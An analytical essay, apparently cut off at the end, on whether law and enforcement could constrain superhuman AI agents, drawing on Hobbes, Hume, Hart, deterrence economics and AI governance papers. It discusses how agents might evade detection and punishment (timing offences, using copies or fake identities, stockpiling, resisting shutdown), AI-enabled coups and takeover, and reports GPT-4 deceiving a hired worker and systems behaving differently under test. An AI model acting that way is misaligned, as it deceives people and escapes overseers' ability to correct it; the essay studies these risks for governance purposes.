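# Governing superhuman agents: why enforcement may fail, and whether powerful agents could check one another

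## Why law can hold people who are roughly equal in power

Laws constrain unwilling people because others can act against anyone who breaks them. Suppose a man robs a bank. The police can look for him, and several officers together can overpower him. A court can jail him or take his savings. While he is hiding, he still needs food and a place to sleep, and anyone who could provide them can refuse or call the police. Now suppose the robber is a computer system running on machines that its pursuers can neither find nor break into. It has its own electricity supply and wants nothing that others could withhold. The police cannot arrest it, a fine would take away nothing it values, and shopkeepers have nothing to refuse it, so nobody can make it stop.

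A *superhuman agent* is an AI system that pursues goals by its own actions and is far more capable than any person or human institution it deals with. The one in the example is hypothetical and deliberately extreme, since it is both stronger than the police and able to do without anyone's help. A real system might have only one of these traits. *Enforcement* is whatever makes an unwilling agent keep a rule, whether by punishment, withdrawal of help, or stopping the agent outright. An agent that keeps the rules because it cares about them needs no enforcement, but whether engineers can build AI systems that care in this way is a separate question.

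*Dependence* is an agent's need for work, goods or consent that others can withhold. The human robber depends on others in many ways. An agent is *self-sufficient* if it can reach its goals and maintain itself without anyone's cooperation. *Interruption* is stopping an agent while it is acting, whether it agrees or not, as an officer does with handcuffs or an engineer does by cutting the power.

Long before AI systems were a concern, philosophers explained that these methods work on people because people are roughly equal in power. Thomas Hobbes, David Hume and H. L. A. Hart each gave a version of this explanation. Their versions rest on somewhat different facts about people, any of which might be untrue of a machine.

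### The argument from equality

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes grants that one man may be plainly stronger or quicker than another, but argues that the difference is never large enough to let him claim a benefit that others can't claim as well. His reason is that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by plotting in secret or by joining with others who are in the same danger.

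A plot works only if the strong man can fail to notice it and a single well-timed blow can defeat him. An alliance works only if its members' combined strength is greater than his. Among human beings, it is far greater. In a town of ten thousand adults, a man ten times as strong as anyone else faces neighbours who together have nearly a thousand times his strength. Strength doesn't add up so neatly, but the margin is wide enough to allow for a good deal of quarrelling and cowardice among the neighbours. An alliance would fail against an opponent stronger than the whole town, and an opponent that could read everybody's letters would be harder to plot against.

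Hobbes finds "yet a greater equality" among people in the faculties of the mind than in bodily strength. This seems the more useful claim for thinking about AI, but Hobbes excludes from it the arts grounded in words, and especially the skill of reasoning from general rules, which is roughly what we would now call science. We would expect a superhuman agent's lead to be largest in scientific and technical skill, so his argument about minds was never meant to cover this case.

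Hobbes also saw what would follow if the premise of equality failed. In the part of the book headed *Of Common-Wealth*, he argues that every man by nature had a right to everything, including a right to rule all the rest. Since nobody could enforce that right, it was safer for each man to give it up and join the others in setting up a sovereign. A man of "Power Irresistible" would have had no reason to give it up, and he could have ruled everybody at his own discretion. Hobbes has God in mind, but the reasoning applies to anyone who cannot lose. He goes on to conclude that such a being has a natural right to rule. We need not accept that conclusion to accept his factual claim that people submit to a common law because they could lose without one.

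In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that the rules of justice, by which he mostly means rules about property, exist only because they are useful to people in their actual circumstances. He supports this with cases in which the rules would serve no purpose. People would not need them if nature supplied everyone with more than he could want, or if everyone cared for his neighbour exactly as much as for himself. The rules also stop being useful after a shipwreck, when nobody blames the survivors for seizing whatever keeps them alive.

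In one of these cases, Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could not resist us and could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks that what he calls the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us. In his view, they could own nothing against our will and would have to give up whatever we wanted immediately. He would not call this a society, because a society "supposes a degree of equality".

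Hume's test is easier to pass than Hobbes's, because a creature that could never kill its master might still make its resentment felt by hurting him, robbing him, or refusing to work at harvest. This helps the weak in most human settings, but it helps humans less against a superhuman agent. Hume wrote as one of the strong. If the agent takes the place of "us" in his example, humans become the creatures, and they keep their houses and their lives only for as long as the agent permits. The only remaining check would be the agent's compassion, if it had any.

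A different case in the same section is about need. Hume imagines that each human being could preserve himself and propagate his kind without any dealings with others. So solitary a being, he says, would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. Forbearance towards others would serve no purpose, so no reasonable man would practise it. Justice doesn't bind these beings because none of them gets anything from the rest, even though they aren't strong and may be exactly equal to one another. The example fits an AI system imperfectly, since Hume cuts off all contact between his solitary beings and assumes that each loves himself alone. A self-sufficient AI system could be in constant contact with people and might want the land they live on. That makes the case worse than Hume's, if anything, because his solitary beings have few occasions for conflict.

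*Hume on Resentment* (Baier, 1980) points out that Hume was late to include equality among the conditions of justice. His earlier *Treatise* listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. Baier thinks he added equality because he was worrying about the relations between men and women, and the text partly supports her. Hume remarks that men, when united, have the bodily force to keep women in something like slavery, but that women can usually "break the confederacy" and win a share of the rights. This is possible because the stronger party is a group whose strength lasts only while its members stay united, and the weaker party can influence those members one at a time. A single agent with a single set of goals could not be divided in this way.

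### Limited strength and the need for help

The latest and most careful version of this argument comes from the Oxford legal philosopher Hart (1961). In *The Concept of Law*, he uses five facts about human life to explain why every legal system contains certain rules, such as those against killing and theft. People are vulnerable to attack, they are approximately equal, their altruism is limited, their resources are limited, and their understanding and strength of will are limited. Given these facts, and given that people generally want to survive, they have good reason to accept rules of mutual restraint and to back them with force.

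Hart uses the term *approximate equality* for the fact that no individual is powerful enough to dominate the others "without co-operation" "for more than a short period". He adds that even the strongest must sleep at times, and are not superior to anyone while asleep.

That sentence contains two separate conditions. The first is that no single person is strong enough to overpower everyone else. The second is that anyone who rules over millions does it with the help of soldiers, clerks, tax collectors and cooks, any of whom might stop helping. Hart's claim is therefore compatible with the existence of dictators, because very little of a dictator's enormous power is his own physical strength. Hobbes seems to have moved towards the same view. Field argues in *Hobbes and the Question of Power* that Hobbes first treated a person's power as his natural faculties and later as a capacity that social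 relations create. If this is right, most of what people call individual power comes from other people, who can withdraw it.

The two conditions can fail separately. A hermit who grows his own food and wants no company won't be troubled by a boycott, but two constables can still carry him off. A giant who can defeat any army but can't farm is safe from arrest, but he needs the farmers' food, and they may be able to bargain with it. He might instead terrify them into working, which is a difficulty for this kind of restraint. In each case one part of enforcement fails and another survives, at least for a while. Enforcement fails completely only against an agent that is stronger than everyone else combined and also needs none of them. An argument that it would fail completely against an AI system therefore has to show that the system needs no one else, as well as that it is very capable.

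Hart lists vulnerability separately from equality. People can kill or injure one another, but he observes that this too could change, since some animals have shells or exoskeletons that make them almost immune to attack by their own kind. His example of the sleeping strong man shows how closely vulnerability and equality are connected. Others can beat the strong man because he has one body, in one place, and must sleep every night. A program that runs without rest as many copies in many buildings has no such period of weakness, or at least not the same one, even if each copy is no cleverer than a person.

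Hart is explicit that none of these facts had to be so. People are approximately equal, for example, but he says there might have been men immensely stronger than the rest and better able to do without sleep, who "might have much to gain by aggression" and little to gain from restraint. He separates statements of these facts from both definitions and ordinary statements of fact, because their truth depends on human beings and their world keeping the salient features they have. The claim that law needs people to be roughly equal was therefore already part of a standard account of law in 1961, and did not begin with people who worry about AI. Hart also described fairly exactly what would make his account stop applying.

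Hart claims only that if the facts changed, the strong would lose one reason for restraint, namely that it serves their interests. It doesn't follow that they would attack. Hart also says that people obey rules from several motives, including concern for others and respect for the rules for their own sake. A superhuman agent might have such motives too, but then it would be restrained by its own character rather than by enforcement.

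The same equality explains why punishment works. On Hart's account, most people can see that the rules benefit them and will cooperate freely, and they normally outnumber and outmatch any likely combination of criminals. A police force draws on that greater strength. If some people were vastly more powerful than others and had no need of their forbearance, the criminals might be the stronger side. Sanctions could not then succeed, and Hart thinks that attempting them would involve dangers at least as great as those they were meant to remove. People tend to forget that a failed arrest of someone stronger than the police can make matters worse.

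### Several strong powers, or one

Hart expects that in such a world the weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get, and live under their "protection". Because resources are scarce, there would be several centres of power, each led by a strong man. The strong men would sometimes fight, but the risk of defeat might keep an uneasy peace between them, and they might accept some rules on matters none of them cared to fight over. This is an early version of a proposal about AI that relies on *peer agents*, which are agents close enough in power that none can defeat all the others together. Hart's strong men are peers in this sense, though far stronger than everybody else, and they impose on one another some of the restraint that law can't supply.

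Relations between states are the nearest thing to a real example, and Hart used them so that his argument would not depend on giants. States have differed vastly in strength. For centuries, he says, this made organised sanctions impossible and confined international law to matters that did not touch "vital" issues. The situation has improved since he wrote, but not dramatically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*, international law still has no comprehensive system of executive and judicial enforcement comparable to that of a developed domestic legal system. Traditionally, states enforced their rights by "self-help", each acting on its own account. Lesser (2014), in *H.L.A. Hart on International Law*, says that states can enforce the law against weak, defeated or unpopular countries, though even then rather haphazardly, and that enforcement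 against strong countries and victors may be impossible.

Later writers have disputed much of what Hart said about international law. Payandeh (2010), in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, rejects Hart's view that international law is law but not a legal system. Jeremy Waldron, in *International Law*, finds Hart's treatment a frustrating mixture of "insight and obtuseness". But Waldron counts the discussion of missing sanctions as insight, and the pattern Lesser describes supports that discussion.

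The comparison with states gives reasons for both hope and doubt about governing superhuman agents. Rules that cannot be enforced still have some value. States make treaties and regard themselves as bound by them, and Lesser reports that nobody has doubted that a newly independent state comes under the general obligations of international law, whether or not it has signed anything. Rules can evidently do much to coordinate states when nobody's vital interests are at stake. But states are a mild case of inequality, because even the most powerful one consists of human beings who sleep, trade with foreigners and sometimes refuse orders. Since enforcement is already patchy against states, it is hard to be optimistic about enforcing rules against an agent with none of these weaknesses. Hart also wondered whether atomic weapons, once available to all, might redress the balance between strong and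 weak states. He left the question open, but it suggests that technology can create rough equality as well as destroy it.

The opposite of a world of peers is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency would be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten. The definition doesn't imply that a singleton is good or bad, but Bostrom sees real advantages in one, since it could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that a world of many independent powers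 cannot.

A singleton leaves nobody outside it to enforce rules against it. Bostrom observes that when one state among many goes bad, others may overtake or invade it, and its people may leave or adopt better ideas from abroad. These correctives would not work against a bad singleton, which might also be permanent if its surveillance and security technology were good enough. He thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton of some sort, but he presents this only as an opinion about the very long run, supported mainly by a historical trend towards larger political units. He is more specific about how an AI singleton might arise. An agency that gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough could use that lead to stop everybody else from catching up.

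Bostrom allows that a singleton need not be a single mind, so the distinction between peers and a singleton is less sharp than it looks. A moral code could be a singleton if its followers treated one another better than they treated outsiders, if they could monitor and enforce compliance, and if everyone eventually found it worthwhile to join. A group of peer agents would come close to this if they policed one another thoroughly enough everywhere, or if they agreed to run the world for their own benefit.

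### What the weak are owed and what they can enforce

Many readers find something repugnant in this argument, particularly in Hume's version, because it seems to make justice a privilege of those who can hit back. The people with the strongest claim to protection are often the least able to secure it, and a theory that excludes them for that reason looks like an excuse for mistreating them. Hume knew that people had used it that way. He writes that the great superiority of Europeans over the Indians "tempted us to imagine" that the Indians were in the same position as his helpless creatures, and that Europeans then threw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity.

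Baier reads the passage more charitably. She points out that children have no part in making the laws, yet the laws adults agree on may give them rights, so powerlessness does not by itself exclude anyone from the rules. She takes Hume to mean that the weak cannot depend on conventions that serve the interests of the strong, because the weak have no control over whether those conventions cover them. Hart says something similar about societies that have left whole groups of people unprotected.

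Read this way, the argument is about security. Relative power affects what the weak can enforce, but not what they are owed. Human beings might have every moral claim to decent treatment from a superhuman agent, and the agent might even acknowledge the claim, yet they might be unable to do anything if it changed its mind. One can therefore accept what Hobbes, Hume and Hart say about enforcement while rejecting Hume's view of where justice comes from.

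Hart's conditions also suggest the order in which to test enforcement against a superhuman agent. Punishment comes first because legal systems rely on it most. It works largely by deterrence, which means making the expected penalty for an act exceed the gain, so the agent must value something that others can take away or damage. Where threats fail, people may still be able to withhold work, goods or consent that the agent needs. If it needs nothing from them, somebody has to stop it by force. If no human institution can do that, the remaining candidates are other agents of about the same strength, which would have to watch one another and jointly stop any that broke the rules. This report calls that arrangement a *mutual check*. It would recreate among machines the approximate equality that Hart found among people.

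## How punishment deters, and where it stops working

A driver who is thinking of parking illegally compares the convenience with the fine and the chance of getting one. In *Crime and punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) built a theory of law enforcement on this kind of reasoning and asked which policies a society should adopt against illegal behaviour. A government can change its chance of catching and convicting an offender by spending more or less on police and courts, and it can change the size and form of the punishment. Becker concluded that, because enforcement is expensive, there is an optimal amount of crime, which Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, describes as the amount that minimises society's total loss. This approach is sensible for crimes like car theft, but less so for an offence from which a society could not recover.

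Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish "disappearing defendants", who escape a penalty because nobody catches them, from defendants who escape because they cannot pay. A superhuman agent might escape in a third way that rarely arises with people. Even if the authorities knew exactly what it had done and it had plenty to lose, they might be unable to make it submit.

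We can extend Becker's model to cover this by adding one term. Let b be the agent's gain from breaking a rule, and p the chance that somebody detects the offence and identifies the offender. Let q be the chance that the authorities can then impose the penalty, and s the cost of that penalty to the agent. An agent that cares only about consequences complies when

b < p × q × s

Suppose an AI agent that trades shares could gain 100 by using stolen information. If the chance of detection (p) is 0.5, the chance that punishment succeeds after detection (q) is 0.9, and the penalty (s) is 300, the expected penalty is 135. This exceeds the gain, so the agent doesn't use the information. If the agent becomes much better at hiding what it does and resisting punishment, so that p falls to 0.1 and q to 0.2, the expected penalty falls to 6. Deterring the agent would then require a penalty above 5,000.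 If only p had fallen, the penalty would need to be just over 1,111, and if only q had fallen, just over 1,000.

Raising the penalty strengthens deterrence only until the agent stands to lose everything it values. If that is worth 300, threatening to take 5,000 deters the agent no more than threatening to take 300.

The relevant values of p and q are also the agent's own estimates for the particular occasion. Inspectors might catch half of all frauds but none of those committed on a Sunday night. A clever agent would wait for Sunday night, when p is zero. Official detection rates would therefore overstate the risk to an agent that could choose when to act.

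### Detecting the offence and finding the offender

In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt examines how well the methods people use to control human employees and representatives would work on AI agents. Monitoring is difficult even with humans. A company often hires an engineer because it lacks the engineer's skills, so it may be unable to judge whether he has followed safety standards. An AI agent may act much faster than people can follow, on tasks whose results are hard to evaluate, such as running an online shop. Kolt cites Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who observe that it is somewhat circular to ask humans to supervise systems designed to outperform humans. An overseer could watch every action of such a system and still not recognise the one that broke the rules.

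Machines are also easier to watch than people in some ways. Developers can record everything an AI agent does, read the reasoning it writes out before acting, and run experiments on it that nobody could run on an employee. For an agent of modest ability, p could well be higher than for a human in the same job. However, Kolt notes that the written reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. A complete record is also of limited use if nobody can read it all or understand what it shows.

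Even when the offence is obvious, the authorities have to decide which agent committed it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term *agent instance* for a model running for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. They think instances of the same model may deserve different treatment because they can behave differently. Criminal law has had little need for this distinction, since a human offender has one body and cannot copy it.

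Suppose a thousand copies of an AI agent share a goal, and one of them steals money to advance it. If the authorities delete the thief, the group loses a thousandth of its members and may be able to replace the lost copy in minutes. Threatening to delete all thousand would be a much stronger deterrent, but carrying out the threat would punish copies that had done nothing, and it would require finding them all. If the copies didn't share a goal, the threat would give each one a reason to report the others, but it would also make each one liable for conduct it might be unable to prevent.

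An agent can also act through others. Kolt discusses agents that create other AI agents, or hire people, to do part of a task. The instance that commits the offence may have been created that day and may be gone before anyone investigates. Chan and colleagues warn about *Sybil attacks*, in which someone creates many fake identities to undermine a system such as an online vote. An agent with many identities can abandon any that acquires a criminal record.

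### Carrying out the penalty

A court's judgment punishes nobody until someone carries it out. Among people, q is often high because they are approximately equal, as Hart described. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists the penalties that might replace fines and prison for an AI agent: disabling it, cancelling its registration, barring it from certain activities, confiscating its assets, modifying it or destroying it. Most of these require someone to overcome the agent's resistance, and Kolt thinks this may become impossible in practice once agents are more capable than people.

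Punishment is therefore not really an alternative to force. If nobody can stop the agent, nobody can modify or destroy it as a penalty, and the threat to do so is empty. Some penalties don't require overpowering the agent. A bank can freeze an account, for example, because the owner needs the bank's cooperation to spend the money. Such penalties work as long as the agent needs banks.

The authorities must also be willing to punish. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt points out that switching off an agent that does high-stakes work may cause large economic losses. If shutting down an agent that runs a country's electricity grid would cause a week of blackouts, the agent may reasonably expect the government to overlook a minor offence, and perhaps a fairly serious one. Then q would be low even if the off switch worked perfectly.

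### Having something to lose

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) uses a model of accidents to show why people and firms that cannot pay in full for harm they are liable for, whom he calls *judgment proof*, may take too little care. Suppose a haulage firm worth 1 million carries a chemical that could do 10 million of damage, and a precaution costing 200,000 would cut the chance of a spill from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The precaution would prevent 500,000 of damage on average, which is more than it costs. But the firm can never lose more than its 1 million, so the precaution saves it only 50,000 on average. The firm therefore has no financial reason to take the precaution, however large the damages a court might award.

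An AI agent could be judgment proof more thoroughly than a firm that can't pay all the damages it owes, because the firm still cares about losing the money it has. Kolt argues that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, and that they may also be insensitive to reputation. A fine takes nothing from an agent that owns nothing, and prison is hard even to define for a program with no body. Corporations have no bodies either, but fines work on them because their owners and managers are people who want to keep the money.

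This argument can go too far, because an agent that pursues goals usually has something to lose. It cannot pursue them after being deleted. But the loss may be small if the agent expects other copies to carry on with the same goals. An agent that expects its developer to replace it with a newer model in six months is also difficult to threaten, since deletion would take away at most six months of activity.

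Engineers might try to make penalties effective by building agents that want money or continued existence, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. An agent that cares about its own wealth has a conflict of interest with the person it works for, which is the problem that the law on human agents exists to manage. An agent that cares about its freedom has a reason to resist shutdown. In the model, raising s this way also tends to lower q. Developers may be reluctant to cooperate anyway, because a penalty that stops an agent from working can also cost them income.

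Some scholars would instead give AI agents legal rights to own property and make contracts. Kolt reports their argument that this would encourage mutually beneficial trade and make humans safer. It would also give the agents something a court could take away. Kolt worries that the agents might use their rights, as some corporations have, to reshape the law in their own favour. The proposal also works only while courts control the property, because an agent strong enough to keep its assets without a court's help would not fear losing the court's protection.

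Punishment also does little to prevent honest mistakes. Kolt notes that AI agents often cause harm because they cannot do a task, as when a customer service agent gives wrong information about a company's policy. A penalty would not teach it the correct policy. A superhuman agent would presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind, so its motives matter more.

### Checks that fail together

People rarely rely on a single check. If a regulator misses something, a journalist may find it, and voters can remove a minister whom the courts have cleared. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this protection depends on *cognitive comparability*, a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those who are governed. According to Rost, when that parity disappears, checks that used to fail separately begin to fail together.

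His main comparison is with central banks. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than the politicians who oversee them, but the gap is modest. The bank publishes minutes and holds press conferences. Its officials have to testify before the legislature, and legislators with economists on their staff can judge whether the answers make sense. Politicians can also replace the bank's leaders. These checks are largely independent, so if the bank explains itself badly, its officials may still have to answer questions and politicians may still replace its governor.

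Rost then imagines an AI system with limited legal authority and abilities far beyond those of any human institution. Publishing its reasoning would not help if nobody could follow it. Legislators could question it but could not evaluate the answers. They could punish it only if they knew it had done something wrong, and sanctions would work only if the system could not evade them. All these checks would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance for themselves.

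Correlated failures can make extra checks much less useful. Suppose three checks each miss one bad decision in five. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same decision only once in 125 times. If they always fail together, all three miss it once in five times, and the second and third checks add nothing. Correlation is also why the earlier example lowered p and q together. An overseer who cannot tell what an agent is doing is less likely to notice an offence and less likely to know whether a penalty has reached every copy.

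Rost's argument is conceptual, not empirical. He partly defines a "radical" gap in ability as one that makes existing checks stop working, so his claim that they fail under such a gap is partly true by definition. His claim that they fail for a common reason is more informative. It seems right for checks that require understanding, but less obviously right for checks on results, since citizens don't need to understand monetary policy to notice that prices have doubled. Rost answers that a very capable system could shape the measures people use to judge it, and that people might be unable to tell which results it had caused. This is plausible for economic statistics, but less plausible for a famine.

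Rost also assumes a single system that is minimally aligned, meaning it at least tries to do its assigned job. Deterrence is meant for agents that don't try, so this makes his case too favourable. His case may also be too pessimistic because it considers only one system. He acknowledges that several superintelligent systems with different objectives might check one another, and that this would change parts of his analysis.

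### Punishing people instead, and other replies

If threats do not work on an agent, they may still work on its developers and operators, which have bank accounts, offices and reputations, and whose executives courts can jail. Kolt favours holding such companies liable for unsafe agents. Many parties may have contributed to the harm, including the firm that built the agent, the firm that offered it to the public and the customer who used it. He suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

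If liability depended on how closely an operator controlled its agent, operators could avoid it by controlling their agents less. Courts often limit liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Companies can also be judgment proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, since a disaster may cost far more than even the largest company is worth. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers requiring dangerous businesses to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy insurance. Compulsory insurance tends to make businesses more careful if insurers can observe how much care they take, but it weakens their incentive to be careful if insurers cannot. An insurer would have to judge whether a developer had taken proper care with a superhuman agent, which is about as difficult as regulating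 the agent directly.

The threat of liability can do a lot before a company releases an agent, because the company may test it for longer or not build it at all. But the threat has to reach the company while it can still control the agent, since suing the company does nothing to restrain an agent that has escaped. Victims can collect compensation only if a working court and a solvent defendant still exist.

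Another reply is to register agents, much as governments register cars. Chan and colleagues propose *identity binding*, which means verifying a person's or company's identity and linking it to a particular agent or its actions. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the information and release it when someone takes legal action. The agent could also carry an ID listing its certificates, such as those for the tools it has access to, and other agents could refuse to deal with it if it lacked certain safeguards.

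Registration would raise p for most ordinary agents and make it easier to sue the companies responsible. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, and that people can strip identifying data from content and may be able to remove watermarks. The scheme also assumes that an agent cannot run unregistered copies of itself or borrow an honest person's identity. The best way to counter such evasion is for banks, websites and other agents to refuse unregistered customers, so that any agent that needs to trade has to identify itself. An agent that needed nothing from them could still ignore the system, and identifying an agent does not give anyone the power to punish it.

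Engineers might avoid the need for threats by building agents that obey the law because it is the law. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt contrasts two views of legal obedience. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes recommended looking at law as a "bad man" would, caring only about the material consequences. Hart thought that in a healthy legal system people also take an *internal point of view*, using the rules as standards for judging their own conduct and other people's. An agent with this attitude would comply even when p, q and s were all zero. It might also respect a law's purpose where a bad man would look for loopholes.

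Kolt calls the attempt to build such agents *legal alignment*. Researchers have written tests of whether AI agents commit insider trading, deceive customers or infringe copyright, and he reports that instructing an agent to follow the relevant law sometimes helps. The harder problem is telling whether an agent is committed to the law or behaves well only when observed. Current AI systems often recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A superhuman agent might commit only violations that humans could not readily detect. Developers could use other AI systems to do the testing, but Kolt warns that those systems are susceptible to the same faults.

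Even an agent that sincerely obeyed the law would be only as safe as the law itself. Legislators wrote existing law for humans, using ideas such as the "reasonable person" and the "guilty mind". One proposal is to have AI agents avoid anything that would be illegal if a human did it. That would rule out theft and fraud, but Kolt points out that billions of agents could each make rapid, lawful decisions that were individually harmless but destructive in total. Legislators would have to notice the damage and change the law. Law-abiding agents also protect people only if people keep control of what the law says. Governments have already begun using AI systems to help draft legislation, and Kolt gives the example of an agent that writes lenient cryptocurrency rules so that it can trade online itself.

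## What keeps the powerful dependent on others, and what would end it

Around 1550, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why whole nations obey a tyrant who has only two eyes and two hands, like any of his subjects. In his *Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, he answered that the subjects supply the other eyes and hands, since the spies and soldiers who keep them down come from among them. He argued that they don't need to fight the tyrant, because he would fall as soon as they stopped supporting him.

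La Boétie also explained why this rarely happens. Five or six people have access to the tyrant and share his plunder. Six hundred others hold profitable posts under them and look after six thousand more. A great many people would therefore lose something if the tyrant fell.

Hume argued in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741) that because the governed are always stronger than their governors, rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he meant mainly people's belief that the government is useful to them and has a right to rule. He thought this held even for despots, though fewer people's opinions mattered. A Roman emperor could force his ordinary subjects to obey, but he had to persuade his own guards.

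*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, sets out a theory based on the size of a leader's *winning coalition*, the people whose support he must keep to stay in power. He draws them from a larger pool called the *selectorate*. Suppose a general needs the support of 100 officers and can recruit them from a pool of 1,000. A rival who overthrew him would also need only 100, so an officer who helped the rival would have roughly a one in ten chance of keeping his place afterwards. If the pool were 100,000, the chance would be one in a thousand. Supporters who are easy to replace will therefore stay loyal for smaller rewards. The theory also predicts that a leader with a small coalition will buy its support with private favours, because enriching a hundred officers costs less than providing good roads and courts for millions.

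Refusal works by withholding help that the ruler needs. Soldiers can decline to shoot, officials can decline to sign, and suppliers can stop delivering fuel. One person's refusal is seldom enough, because the ruler can usually find someone else to do the job. In 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and then his deputy resigned rather than do it. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, though the outcry hurt Nixon badly.

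Suppose a president orders 100 officers to arrest the legislature, and the operation needs 80 people. It fails if at least 21 officers refuse. An officer willing to be the twenty-first to refuse may be afraid to be the first, so the president will try to keep the officers from learning what the others think. If he also has 50 loyal reservists, 71 officers have to refuse to stop the arrests. If he has 80, the arrests can go ahead even if all 100 officers refuse.

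### AI labour as a substitute

AI systems could fill the role of the reservists. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could free a ruler from relying on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers.

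They estimate the number of possible substitutes from computing power. They expect the largest AI company to have enough by 2030 for about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems used computation as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between a million and ten billion of them. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, whereas the average American works about 1,800. The estimate is very rough, since its top is ten thousand times its bottom, but even a million experts would be a large staff for one person.

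Davidson and colleagues warn of *singular loyalty*, in which the AI workforce obeys one person or a small group. In one scenario, a government facing a hostile power hurries to buy robot soldiers. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. Some robots later obey an illegal order that helps a coup. The new ruler can then use AI workers to break strikes, and eventually replace even the people who supported the coup. In terms of Bueno de Mesquita's theory, the pool of possible supporters has become enormous and the ruler doesn't have to reward its members.

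A ruler may not need to automate everything. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Similarly, a government that could keep its power stations and police running at half strength might outlast a general strike. The paper's scenarios show how a coup could happen but don't estimate how likely one is. They depend on machines far more capable than those of April 2025, when the paper came out, and on institutions that deploy them carelessly.

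Their proposed remedies include requiring AI systems to follow the law and buying military AI from several suppliers, so that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Machines would then refuse illegal orders, as soldiers sometimes do. This could even work better than human refusal, because soldiers may hesitate to be the first to refuse, and a robot trained to refuse would not. But soldiers decide separately, whereas copies of one model would usually all refuse or all obey. If somebody had secretly tampered with the model, the whole army could fail at once.

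A ruler with no human helpers would depend entirely on his AI systems. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that if those systems were only pretending to be loyal, they might help him carry out a coup and then take power for themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* thinks such a coup would make an AI takeover very easy, because its leader would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use humans to control it. Other researchers worry about *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose their leverage without a coup, as AI takes over their work.

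### What an AI agent needs from people

An AI agent acting for itself would need chips, electricity and cooling, and somebody would have to replace the parts that fail. It may need money to buy these things and humans to install them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans currently own all the computers.

These needs give people leverage only if they know whom they are helping. Salib and Goldstein describe a safety test in which GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind. It got the labour it needed without the worker's informed consent. Likewise, a technician who repairs a data centre may not know that a rogue agent is running there on stolen computing time.

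Software skill makes this kind of theft easier, and that skill is improving quickly. Salib and Goldstein report that in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but judged it too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. They still consider current systems too weak to compete seriously with humans, and note that people could turn off GPT-4 instantly. But the GPT-4 example is poor evidence about a model that can break into other people's computers. An agent with such skills might be able to obtain money and computing time without anyone's permission.

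A superhuman agent would still need someone to keep its computers running. Salib and Goldstein think humans are far better than AI systems at most tasks that involve handling complicated objects. Their examples are robots folding laundry in 2022 and 2024, which is rather old evidence for an article published in June 2026. They don't expect the human lead in physical work to last very long. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour in 2025, and that mass production might bring this below $1. But they add that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. An agent would still need electricians if its robots were cheap to run but couldn't repair a transformer.

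The full list of physical jobs is also long. Even if robots could run a data centre, someone would have to make the chips, and the chip factory would need machines, chemicals and spare parts from other factories. Software work can advance a great deal without shortening this list much. If the world's workers stopped tomorrow, many power stations would run short of fuel or break down, and the data centres they supply would lose power. Current systems are therefore much closer to not needing people's consent than to not needing their work.

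An agent could become self-sufficient while humans were still better workers in many trades, because it would only have to do each necessary task somehow. For example, a robot could replace a failed part itself, even if it took five times as long as a technician.

An agent could also reduce its dependence on others by stockpiling. Suppose it had its own power supply and robots for routine repairs, but could not make chips. If 5 per cent of its chips failed each year, it would still have about 60 per cent of them after ten years, so a boycott by chip makers would take a long time to hurt it. Humans need food within weeks, so if the agent could disrupt farming or transport, they would probably have to give in first.

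### A bargain with the agent

People could offer to trade with an agent as long as it still needs something from them. Kolt worried that AI agents with property might use it to reshape the law in their favour. Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, think it is more dangerous to give them none. Under present law, an AI system belongs to its developer, who may delete or retrain it at will. If the system has goals of its own, it expects people to stop it from achieving them, and people expect it to resist, so each side has a reason to strike first.

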